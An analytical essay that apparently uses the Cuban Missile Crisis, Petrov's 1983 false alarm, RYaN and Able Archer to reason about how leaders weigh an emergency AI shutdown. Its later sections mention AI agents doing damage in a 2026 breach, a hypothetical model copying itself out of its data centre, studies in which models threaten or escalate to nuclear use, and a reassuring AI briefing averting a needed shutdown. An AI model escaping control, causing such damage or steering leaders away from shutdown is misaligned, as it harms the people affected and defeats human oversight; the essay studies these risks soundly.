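The civilians argued all day at the State Department. Bundy now had the support of Taylor, the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, the treasury secretary Douglas Dillon and the CIA director John McCone. Two days earlier, in *Memorandum by Director of Central Intelligence McCone*, McCone (1962) had proposed giving Khrushchev and Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, 24 hours to start dismantling the weapons and then launching a massive surprise strike. McNamara opposed the air strike, and George Ball of the State Department was wavering. Robert Kennedy said that a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor was not in the American tradition. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* therefore overstates the advisers' agreement when it claims that almost all of them recommended air strikes. It uses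 that claim to suggest that an AI system might have done the same. The advisers split into working groups, and each group refined one of the two plans.

Kennedy heard the plans on Saturday afternoon, at a meeting that lasted two hours and forty minutes (National Security Council minutes, 1962). He chose the blockade but did not rule out an air strike. On Sunday morning, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, Taylor brought Walter Sweeney, the general in charge of planning the strike, to see him. Kennedy announced the blockade on television on Monday 22 October.

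### 27 October

The blockade could stop new weapons, but work on the missiles already in Cuba continued. On Friday 26 October Khrushchev sent a private letter that seemed to offer to withdraw them if the United States promised not to invade. On Saturday morning he publicly added a demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) contains an edited transcript of the long day of talks that followed.

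Kennedy thought at once that the public offer would look fair to most people. The Jupiters had little military value, and his administration had tried to remove them the year before. Nearly everyone else objected that a trade would betray Turkey and split NATO. Bundy preferred to answer the private letter as if the public one had not arrived. Kennedy kept returning to what would happen if he refused the trade and then had to fight. He said that everybody's courage would go once blood began to flow, and that people would decide afterwards that the trade had been a pretty good proposition. That evening Taylor told the other Chiefs that the president seemed to be the only one in favour of the trade, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*.

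One adviser did change Kennedy's mind. Kennedy was sure that Khrushchev could not drop his demand about Turkey after making it publicly. Llewellyn Thompson, the group's specialist on the Soviet Union, told him flatly that he disagreed. Thompson thought Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy agreed to try a reply to Khrushchev's first letter, without quite believing it would work.

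During the afternoon, the Chiefs recommended a major air strike no later than Monday 29 October, followed by an invasion, unless there was irrefutable evidence that the Soviets were dismantling the missiles. News then arrived that a Soviet anti-aircraft missile had shot down a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

Officials had already told NATO that they would answer an attack of this kind, and the first reaction in the room was to do so. "They've fired the first shot," said Paul Nitze, an assistant defence secretary, according to the History News Network. Taylor wanted to bomb the site responsible the next day. McNamara wanted to do it at dawn and send more reconnaissance planes in behind the bombers. Kennedy seems to have gone along with this for a time, since he turned to the wording of an announcement, but the speaker labels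 are unreliable at this point.

Kennedy put off retaliating at the evening meeting. He wanted to keep the day "clean" and wait until Sunday afternoon for an answer from Moscow. He thought hitting one gun or one missile site was the worst choice, because it would expose the pilots without removing the threat. If the Cubans or Soviets fired on American planes again and no satisfactory answer came, he would consider destroying all the anti-aircraft missile sites on Monday. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) lists other decisions from that evening that fit this mix of delay and preparation. Kennedy called up 24 air reserve squadrons, with 14,000 people and 300 troop carriers, for a possible invasion. He also agreed to let a Soviet tanker through if it crossed the blockade line, and declined to approve a message of protest to Khrushchev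 about the plane.

The generals' discussion of the U-2 was more complicated than the familiar story, in which they demanded revenge and the president refused. When Taylor asked whether to destroy the site that had shot the plane down, LeMay said no: "We have little to gain and a lot to lose." Wheeler agreed, fearing that Khrushchev might fire one of his missiles in return. Both still wanted the full strike, which was consistent, because a small reprisal would leave the missiles in Cuba able to fire, while a large one might disable them. The generals were therefore pressing Kennedy more for a war within two days than for a single act of retaliation.

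While ExComm argued, Kennedy was also using a private channel. At about 7.45 that evening, Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. He told Dobrynin that there could be no public deal over Turkey, but that the Jupiters would probably go in due course anyway. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (Dobrynin, 1962), he also warned that the American military was demanding permission to answer fire with fire. Bundy and Blight think that only about five advisers knew of the meeting. The others went on debating the trade without knowing that the president had privately conceded most of it.

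Khrushchev gave way the next day. The two offers had reached Moscow on the same night, so we cannot tell from his acceptance which one he needed, or whether Thompson or Kennedy had been right about him.

### What the advisers had wrong

The first mistake came before the crisis, when American intelligence analysts judged in an estimate of 19 September that the Soviet Union would gain a considerable military advantage from missiles in Cuba but would not take so large a risk. McCone alone disagreed, because he could not see why the Soviets would install so many air defences in Cuba unless they had something to protect. Carter then wrongly told Kennedy on 16 October that the analysts had expected the missiles to make no difference to the military balance.

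McCone had reasoned better than everyone else from the same facts, which is a good argument for having a dissenter in the room. But that did not make him a safe guide to what to do next. On 17 October he recommended a massive surprise strike on Cuba, which held far more than anyone in Washington knew.

On 20 October the CIA estimated that 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba. The true number was more than 40,000, according to Klein, writing for History.com. The Soviets had dressed some of them as farm advisers and kept many more below decks during the voyage.

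The error about nuclear weapons was worse. On 16 October, Carter reported no evidence of warheads near the launchers and only one suspicious building elsewhere. The first warheads had arrived in Cuba twelve days earlier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* puts the total at 158 by the time of the blockade. According to papers published by the National Security Archive, 36 of these warheads were for medium-range missiles, and another 24, for longer-range missiles, never left their ship. The other 98 were tactical weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield: 80 warheads for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and six bombs for aircraft. American intelligence did not detect any of these warheads while they were in Cuba, and the last of them left on 1 December, more than a month after the public crisis ended.

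An American landing force would have sailed towards those weapons. The Federation of American Scientists thinks an invasion would most likely have led Soviet troops to use them against the beaches and the American naval base at Guantánamo. That is probable but not certain. Beloborodov, a Soviet commander quoted in the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), said that using them would have been the beginning of the end and that only madmen could start a nuclear war.

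Another error made the case for a surprise attack look stronger than it was. LeMay warned on 19 October that if Kennedy gave any notice, the mobile missiles would "disappear into the woods", and Taylor had said much the same three days before. Naftali and Zelikow note that the missiles, with all their equipment, were far too large to hide in dense woods, and that officials took several more days to realise this.

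The hawks and doves of ExComm disagreed widely, but they all got their facts from the same photographs and agencies. Kennedy could learn a good deal about the risks of each plan by having McNamara and LeMay argue, but neither could have told him that there were 40,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. Advisers who depend on one source can all be wrong together, and their arguments may hide the problem, since a leader who has heard a fierce debate will feel well informed. Late in the crisis, on 27 October, intelligence officers told the Chiefs of possible Soviet ground forces with modern equipment, and Wheeler said he was afraid there were nuclear weapons in Cuba, but the Chiefs still recommended the invasion.

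### Why Kennedy could refuse

Kennedy was lucky that his choice was safer than he knew. But he had reasons for it, and fairly specific conditions let him act on them.

Kennedy had time to decide. The blockade was a minor idea on the first evening and became the leading one only after two days of work. Several people changed sides more than once, and a few days of secrecy let them do this without embarrassment. A leader with an hour to decide on an AI shutdown would have time only for something like that first evening's discussion.

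Kennedy had advisers who disagreed and could say so to his face. Each faction also worked out its own plan in detail, so he could refuse one and still have another. His presence in the room mattered a good deal too. While he was out for part of the late afternoon on 27 October, McNamara led the others through what would follow an attack on Cuba: an invasion, a Soviet strike on the missiles in Turkey, and at least a NATO attack on Soviet ships or bases in the Black Sea. The group grew steadily more pessimistic about diplomacy. When Kennedy returned, McNamara, Ball and McCone were apparently out drafting letters, so Bundy asked Thompson to sum up, and Thompson urged Kennedy to give the reply to the first letter a chance. In Bundy and Blight's account, this steadied the president. It also suggests that much can depend on who happens to brief a leader first.

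Kennedy formed a judgement of the stakes that did not come from the briefing papers. He thought about Berlin, how the allies would see the choice, and what people would say after a war had begun. He was also sceptical of military promises. A few weeks earlier, troops had been slow to reach a riot at the University of Mississippi, and he had complained on tape about the army's talk of split-second timing. On 16 October he said the crisis showed that the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 had been right, "If we had done it right." Brookings repeats the usual explanation that he had learned caution from that invasion and from combat in the Second World War. The invasion may have made him more cautious, but in this remark he drew a different lesson from it.

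The channel to Dobrynin let Kennedy bargain without going through the people who opposed the bargain. This strengthened his practical authority and weakened theirs. But people who did not know about the concession could not warn him if it was a bad one.

### Events outside his control

Nobody in ExComm questioned that the decision was the president's. But on 27 October much of the danger came from people who were acting without waiting for his decision. Strategic Air Command was on full nuclear alert, and McNamara had warned on the first evening of the crisis that alerting it would carry its own risks.

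That same day another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error, and Soviet fighters took off to meet it. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) describes Kennedy deciding to keep the incident quiet unless the Soviets made it public. The National Security Archive quotes him as saying that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word". A Soviet officer could have mistaken the plane for the last reconnaissance before an attack, and none of Kennedy's decisions about Cuba would have helped.

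The most famous episode involved B-59, one of four Soviet submarines that had sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships and aircraft hunted it until its batteries ran down and it had to surface on the night of 27 October. Temperatures inside had reached 50 degrees Celsius, and sailors had fainted. In the popular account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war had begun and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was also on board, stopped him.

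The evidence for the B-59 story is thinner than its fame suggests. According to the National Security Archive, the story came from Vadim Orlov, who headed the submarine's radio intercept unit, through a journalist in 1995. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a fuller version in 2012. In his account, American planes had fired around the boat, and Savitsky called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called him back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Two other men from B-59 later supported the claim that Savitsky gave the order, but none of these four men witnessed the exchange on the conning tower.

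Arkhipov witnessed the incident, but his only public account leaves out the central event. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, from a 1997 conference in Moscow, he attacked the 1995 article as part of a plot to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, blinding searchlights and more than 300 cannon shells. The captain might have dived by instinct and treated the firing as war, he said, but the lights had dazzled him so badly that he could not give orders. Arkhipov claimed no part in what followed. He had reasons to protect the navy's reputation, and the submarine commanders kept the incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962, so his silence does not disprove the story. The safest conclusion is that a frightened captain with a nuclear weapon and poor communications with Moscow came close to a terrible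 mistake, though nobody can be sure how close. Kennedy had discussed the navy's signalling procedures with his advisers but knew nothing of the incident.

Historians have become less willing to describe the crisis as a triumph of presidential judgement. Recent histories tend to treat it as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe, according to the Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. Sherwin (2012), one of these historians, begins *One Step from Nuclear War* with the war that did not happen and puts the North American dead at more than 200 million. The men who made the decisions also shaped much of the early story. Bundy himself transcribed the tapes of 27 October, and he wrote that none of Kennedy's admirers need be ashamed of them. His co-editor, James Blight, inferred that Kennedy went to bed that night knowing he would not go to war. That is a guess, and it is hard to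 reconcile with the reserve squadrons and the talk of air strikes on Monday.

Kennedy had also helped to create his own predicament. On the afternoon of 16 October, Robert Kennedy was discussing a new programme of sabotage against Cuba. The president had publicly promised in September not to allow offensive missiles there. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers at the meeting on the missiles on the evening of 16 October. Because he had made the promise, he thought doing nothing would now increase the risk.

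## What did computers tell Soviet officers and leaders in 1983?

Kennedy's advisers argued over photographs that human analysts had interpreted. In 1983, computers did part of that work for the Soviet Union. On 26 September, one of them analysed satellite signals and gave a false warning that American missiles were on their way. Soviet officers dismissed it within minutes. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was developing another to work out whether the United States might be about to risk a surprise attack. It is hard to tell how far anyone trusted the KGB's calculations, or whether they added to Soviet fears during a NATO exercise that November.

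Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were already bad. In March Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced plans for a defence against missiles. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. NATO was about to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners thought these would cut warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missiles could not in fact reach Moscow, and the Soviets had overestimated their range, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board, an independent body, had spent a year investigating what Soviet leaders feared at the time.

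### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

Before the 1980s the Soviet Union relied on radars around its borders, which gave about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. Satellites that could detect the launch itself increased the warning time to 25 or 30 minutes. The satellite system, called Oko, monitored the American missile fields for the heat of rocket engines, and a computer on the ground assessed whether a signal was a launch. The system's designers were proud that a computer, not a person, made this assessment.

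Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command that night at Serpukhov-15, the bunker outside Moscow that received the satellite data. The system reported five missiles, one after another, according to Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. Petrov later recalled that the computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

Petrov was suspicious because the computer reported only five missiles. His training had taught him to expect hundreds, and an attack with five would have invited retaliation while leaving nearly all the Soviet missiles intact. He also had no confirmation from radar, and he knew that the system was new. None of this was conclusive. The border radars could not have detected a missile until about 15 minutes after launch, so the lack of confirmation in the first minutes meant little. Brookings points out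 that another officer might have taken five missiles for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. Petrov did not know at the time that he was right, but investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds, which the computer had mistaken for the flames of rockets.

Petrov, whom popular accounts call the man who saved the world, had no authority to launch anything, though some of those accounts put him beside a red launch button. His job was to report to the next command centre, and there were at least three above his: those of the early-warning army, the air defence forces and the General Staff. The alarm went up the chain automatically. The Board thought that at most three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that in an extreme hurry the general secretary of the Communist Party might do so alone. The missiles would not fire without codes that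 only the leadership could release.

It is also uncertain whether those leaders would have launched on a warning. Soviet forces had long planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. If that was still the plan in 1983, believing an alarm would at worst have led to a preliminary command that readied the forces, which would then have waited for nuclear explosions before launching. But according to a CIA paper that the National Security Archive published in November 2025, Soviet doctrine did provide for launch on warning.

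*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from the Russian research institute PIR Center, plays down the story the most. It relies largely on a letter from a retired Russian general, Vasily Lata, who wrote that the satellites were still on trial and not yet connected to the system for ordering retaliation. The main warning centre would have checked the alarm against other sensors in any case. The article also finds inconsistencies in Petrov's interviews. In some he said he was not allowed to use what the operators at the monitors told him, and in others he said their failure to confirm the launch helped him decide.

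The article's corrections are fair, but it goes too far in calling the night routine. It relies mainly on one retired officer and is written with open annoyance at Western praise for Petrov. Petrov quickly contradicted a computer that had rated its alarm as certain, though he was not certain himself. He told the news agency TASS that he rang his superiors after two minutes, so they had a human judgement of the alarm almost as soon as they had the alarm. The historian Miles adds in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the General Staff accepted Petrov's verdict straight away.

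This was fortunate, because the general secretary, Yuri Andropov, was in no state to make a quick decision. He had kidney disease, and his kidneys failed in late September. The Board estimated that Soviet leaders facing a surprise attack would have had at most ten minutes to confer, agree and issue orders. In several articles, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, seemed to question whether ailing leaders could manage this, and he may have been hinting that they should delegate some of their authority to his staff in advance. Andropov had full formal authority but might not have been able to use it.

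### If the machine had been more reliable

Petrov had little trouble doubting a new system, but he would have found it harder to doubt one with a long record of being right.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on any given night is one in 10,000, and that the satellites would certainly detect it. If the system also raises a false alarm on one night in 100, only about one alarm in 100 is real, and an officer should doubt it. If it raises a false alarm on only one night in 100,000, ten alarms out of eleven are real, and an officer should believe it. When one of those rare false alarms occurs, he will report an attack even though his reasoning is sound. Automation bias could make this worse, because people who have worked with a dependable machine for years may stop checking other evidence.

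The good system in the example would still be safer than the poor one unless officers were roughly a thousand times more likely to believe the good system's false alarms. Over ten years the poor system would raise about 36 false alarms, and officers would have to dismiss every one. The good system would have about one chance in 27 of raising any. Officers who have learned to ignore a poor system may also ignore it when an attack is real. Petrov's reasoning would have failed if an enemy really had launched five missiles.

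The same holds for an AI adviser that warns of a loss of control. A leader should want an adviser with a good record, but should expect her staff to check it less as that record grows. When it is wrong, she would need independent evidence, as officers did during the NORAD false alarms.

### RYaN

RYaN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet effort to detect preparations for a surprise attack in time to respond. Soviet intelligence services had gone on alert for such preparations in 1981, according to a CIA study (1997). The men who then ran the Soviet armed forces had lived through the German invasion of June 1941, which caught the country unprepared. RYaN was meant to supply better warning, but Miles notes that the failure in 1941 was one of reaction, not intelligence.

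The programme used both people and a computer model. According to the Board, the model was in use from 1979 and compared overall Soviet and American power. It contained 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. American power was fixed at 100. The model's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, with a comfortable margin at 70. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, reportedly received the results once a month.

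The score measured strength, not what anyone in Washington intended. The analysts assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might well attack. If they were wrong, better data would not have corrected the mistake. People had also chosen the weights, the scale and the danger line, although a score of 45 with a danger line at 40 looks like a reading from a gauge. The Board suspected that such a model appealed to the Soviet leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers. But it could not say how far the model influenced them, and it found no military plan tied to the score.

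Intelligence officers abroad watched for signs that a government was preparing for war. Some signs were military, such as extra maintenance on missiles or the issue of protective suits to troops. The KGB also wanted to know about unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials who suddenly left dinners and balls, blood drives, museums that closed to move their collections, large transfers of money to Swiss banks and the mass slaughter of livestock. The final list, which the Soviet bloc's agencies did not settle until 1986, had 292 items.

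Most of these signs also appear in peacetime. If each of the 292 had a one per cent chance of appearing in a given week for some innocent reason, about three would appear each week on average. An analyst in Moscow who expected an attack would therefore keep finding apparent evidence of one.

The officers who collected intelligence for RYaN were less worried than the people who asked for it. At the KGB's London post, none of the political officers who worked on RYaN thought a surprise attack was close, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They still sent alarming reports about Western military preparations because Moscow kept demanding them, and they came to think that their office was partly to blame for the worry at headquarters. Much of this evidence comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He never believed in the threat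 and suspected that the campaign might be a manoeuvre in Soviet internal politics.

Petrov had passed his doubts up the chain with the alarm, but the London officers sent headquarters only the signs and kept their doubts to themselves. Doubts could easily be lost in the same way when an AI adviser summarises staff reports. If forty officials each pass on a worrying detail because they know the leader's office wants such details, the adviser may present forty pieces of evidence, because it could not tell from the reports that the writers did not believe them. Conversely, if the leader's office was known to dislike alarms about a favoured AI system, officials would leave out details that did worry them.

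The evidence does not support Blank's claim, in *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, that RYaN's software was the main cause of a near-war in November 1983. Blank writes that by then the software had put Soviet power at 45 per cent and convinced leaders that an attack was likely. But the Board dated that score to 1984, and Miles shows that much of RYaN did not yet work. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told his East German colleagues in October 1983 that "the central and fundamental decisions" about the project had yet to be taken. The KGB had housed it in a research institute. Markus Wolf, who headed East German foreign intelligence, thought it a burdensome waste of time. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, wrote in 1985 that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and that his government should be just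 as sceptical of anything Soviet scientists built.

It is hard to reconcile a model in service since 1979 with a project still at the research stage in late 1983, but the two accounts may describe different parts of RYaN. The KGB could have had a working model of the balance of power while its scientists were still arguing about how to combine the warning signs, the main subject of Miles's documents. Either way, the questions Moscow sent out for RYaN probably did more harm in 1983 than any computer output.

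### Able Archer 83

NATO held an exercise called Able Archer every autumn to practise releasing nuclear weapons. It was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters exchange messages and few troops move. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) retells the 1983 scenario, in which proxy wars in the Middle East grow until the Soviet Union takes Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then invades West Germany. NATO fires nuclear weapons at cities in Eastern Europe and, when this fails to stop the advance, launches an all-out attack. The main phase of the exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, after several days of preliminary messages.

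Soviet intelligence had watched the exercise in earlier years, but parts of the 1983 exercise were new. NATO had changed the procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war. The players moved their imaginary forces through each stage of alert, whereas earlier exercises had begun at full alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The National Security Archive (2013) counts at least four such changes and disputes descriptions of the exercise as routine. However, the White House had kept Reagan, the vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of it to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

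The Soviet response was unusually strong. According to the Board, Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. They suspended other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB posts in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases and look for signs of an impending nuclear attack.

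Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US air forces in Europe, learned part of this on the morning of 5 November. He described his response in a January 1989 memo, just before he retired. He had learned from an intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on alert on the evening of 2 November. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied everywhere, it covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron had asked to fly without its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading a combination of weapons it had never carried before, meaning real ones.

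Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the alert level of his own forces. Perroots advised him to watch and wait, because there was too little evidence to justify a real alert. The Soviet units returned to normal within days.

Brookings credits this to a savvy general who realised what was going on. Perroots gave himself much less credit. In December he saw a second report, which had not reached him in time. It showed that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had also been on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that the two reports together gave a much more ominous picture, and that he was not sure what he would have advised with both in hand. Two officials who answered the memo for the CIA described his problem as a paradox, because he believed he had made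 the correct judgement for the wrong reasons.

An AI adviser that merged the two reports on 5 November would have given Perroots a more accurate picture, but it might have led him to a worse decision. Soviet commanders were already nervous and could have mistaken an American alert for the attack they were watching for. Commanders are still better off informed, but Perroots lacked both the full facts about the aircraft and any guidance from Washington on why the Soviet Union might be arming them. Merging the reports faster would have supplied only the facts. A commander who sees armed bombers and has no explanation for them has reason to arm his own, but he has reason to hold still if he knows the other side is frightened.

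The American warning system took about a week to raise any indicator of the halt in Soviet flying. The halt began after dark on a Wednesday, two quiet days led into a weekend, and the Monday was a Soviet holiday, so each day without flights had an innocent explanation. Perroots thought it might be "whistling through the graveyard" to claim that the United States would have detected a real alert.

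### How frightened were the Soviet leaders?

Perroots's memo prompted the Board's investigation. The Board had little doubt that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, and it concluded that some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It wrote that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". But it also admitted that it was hard to judge how worried the Soviets were, and that American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war.

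The Board had read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews, all with American and British officials. This is good evidence of what Soviet aircraft and intelligence officers did, but much weaker evidence of what anyone in the Kremlin thought, since almost all of it reached the Board through Western intelligence. Nate Jones, writing in 2013, argued from declassified American records that the Kremlin really did fear an imminent war. The National Security Archive has since added a February 1984 article from a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff, in which a colonel wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to tell apart from real preparations for aggression. The article is a Soviet source from soon after the events, though people writing in a military journal have their own reasons to stress the threat.

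Miles used the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and interviews with Soviet officials, and found very little alarm. An East German military report on the coming exercise described its scenario accurately and said the nuclear part did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. The Czechoslovak report covered Able Archer in barely more than a page. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no sign of preparations for war. Soviet signals officers monitored the circuits that would carry a real nuclear release order and believed they would recognise one.

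The Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and discussed mainly domestic business. It had called an emergency meeting over the Korean airliner, so it would probably have called one if it had feared an imminent nuclear attack. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said that the Politburo never discussed Able Archer. Andropov was ill in bed, but his guards recalled no urgent visits from advisers. In later interviews, Soviet generals denied that the nuclear forces had gone on high alert. Some missile officers were told that their extra readiness was for the national holiday.

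This is the better evidence about the leadership, but it has gaps. The KGB's archives remain closed, and its allies did not always know what it thought. Retired generals have reasons to deny that they nearly panicked. Sources also disagree about when the Soviet alert ended. Miles says it ended on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, and argues that frightened men would not have relaxed at that moment. The Board put the end at about 11 November, when the exercise was over. If the Board is right, Miles's argument fails.

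Miles also argues from the Petrov incident that if commanders had expected an attack that autumn, they would have questioned Petrov's quick dismissal of the alarm. But they may have distrusted the satellites, as Miles suggests in a footnote about Soviet confidence in Soviet technology. In that case, their calm on 26 September is weak evidence of how they viewed the United States.

On the evidence so far, Soviet air units made unusual and dangerous preparations, and some people in Soviet intelligence were looking hard for signs of an attack. There is no good evidence that the leaders believed an attack was coming or considered striking first. Nobody has shown that the world came to the brink of nuclear war that week, though that is the usual claim. The risk lay more in what might have followed an American counter-alert, and nobody can estimate how large that risk was.

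American leaders received poorly supported advice about Soviet fears of war, and no computer was involved. In May and August 1984, the intelligence agencies told Reagan that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and that the talk of war was propaganda. Miles's evidence suggests that this was closer to the truth than the Board allowed. But the Board's complaint about the agencies' method still holds, because the analysts had no basis for sounding so confident. They admitted that they were uncertain how the Politburo made decisions and had not been able to examine in detail how the Soviet side saw the exercises.

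The Board wanted such estimates to set out each serious explanation, how likely it was, and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Here the explanations were propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and real fear. If real fear had one chance in ten of being correct, "probably propaganda" would have been accurate but useless to a president deciding whether to hold a provocative exercise. He could set his threshold for acting only if he knew about that chance and the harm that ignoring it might cause. An AI adviser could produce estimates in this form quickly and for every report. But the Board did not expect analysts to change their habits unaided, and thought leaders would get such estimates only if they insisted on them.

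## Where does the comparison with nuclear decisions hold, and where does it fail?

Brookings argues that Kennedy, Petrov and Perroots showed better sense than the doctrine of the day when Kennedy chose a blockade, Petrov dismissed the alarm and Perroots advised holding still. In each case, it argues, an AI system trained on that doctrine might have chosen to attack. In 1962 no sensor could prove that the missiles in Cuba lacked warheads, so a "cautious" machine would have destroyed them before they were ready. In September 1983 doctrine probably called for immediate retaliation against any incoming attack. During Able Archer, a machine might have recommended a nuclear alert in case the Soviet Union was using NATO's exercise to hide preparations for a real attack. Brookings concludes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping were right to agree in late 2024 that AI should never have the power to start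 a nuclear war.

The conclusion may well be right, but these three cases are weak support for it because all of them ended well. If a human officer had mistakenly started a nuclear war, few people would have survived to write about it. The Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner only three weeks before Petrov's alarm (The New York Times, *Stanislav Petrov, Soviet Officer Who Helped Avert Nuclear War, Is Dead*, 2017). That was a human misjudgement, but Brookings mentions it only as background. An AI system should be compared with the advisers a leader would otherwise have had, and in October 1962 those advisers often wanted to bomb Cuba. Brookings partly concedes this, warning against assuming that humans will always show restraint and accepting that a very good AI system might have advised restraint.

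Doctrine is also only part of what an AI system learns. The closest match to Brookings' imagined machine was the Soviet RYaN model. Its designers built their fear of a surprise attack into it, though nobody has shown that it pushed Soviet leaders towards war. Modern language models learn from a much wider range of writing, which almost certainly includes accounts of Petrov and Kennedy, so we cannot use them to learn what a machine would have advised in 1962.

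Tests can at least show whether AI advisers lean towards attack. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios, varying which nuclear-armed state was making the decision and asking every question five times. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. Doctrine affected the answers, sometimes towards restraint. In a sample examined closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The answers were also unstable. On 24 per cent of the crisis questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a leader who asked only once could not have known whether the model would give the same kind of answer again.

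Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a King's College London study, gives more support to Brookings. Models led opposing states through simulated crises over many turns, and turned to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Jensen and colleagues add that under pressure these models reduced their violence but never made a concession or withdrew, whereas Kennedy's way out of the 1962 crisis included a concession. A long contest between two models may produce behaviour that a single multiple-choice question does not. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models'.

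Brookings argues against letting a machine make the decision, not against letting one advise. AI Frontiers maintains that no political leader would go to nuclear war on an AI system's advice against her own judgement, since leaders rarely lack self-confidence. That is plausible for a launch, because the adviser would have to persuade her to do something terrible. But a reassuring briefing could prevent a necessary shutdown, because that only requires her to do nothing.

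### When waiting is the danger

In the three nuclear crises, the safe choice was not to attack, and delay usually helped. At a meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026, one panellist argued that slow human channels between governments help to calm a nuclear crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), says that preserving the option of restraint is a policy objective in itself. It also describes the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons as informative but incomplete.

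In a shutdown case, the danger may be failing to act. OpenAI's agents did damage in July 2026 while the tests continued, and the company later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Petrov would be a poor example for an engineer who gets an alarm that an AI model is copying itself out of its data centre. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Petrov put the odds that the American strike was real at 50/50 and reported a false alarm. If the engineer did the same at even odds and the alarm was real, the mistake could be fatal.

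### The action threshold

The difference comes from the costs of the two possible mistakes. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out the formula in the 1970s to decide how likely a disease must be before treatment is better than no treatment. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the net benefit of acting when it is real, and W the cost of acting when it is not. Compared with waiting, acting gains B with probability p and loses W with probability 1 − p. On average, then, acting is better when

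pB > (1 − p)W

Adding pW to both sides gives p(W + B) > W, so the action threshold, p*, is

p* = W / (W + B)

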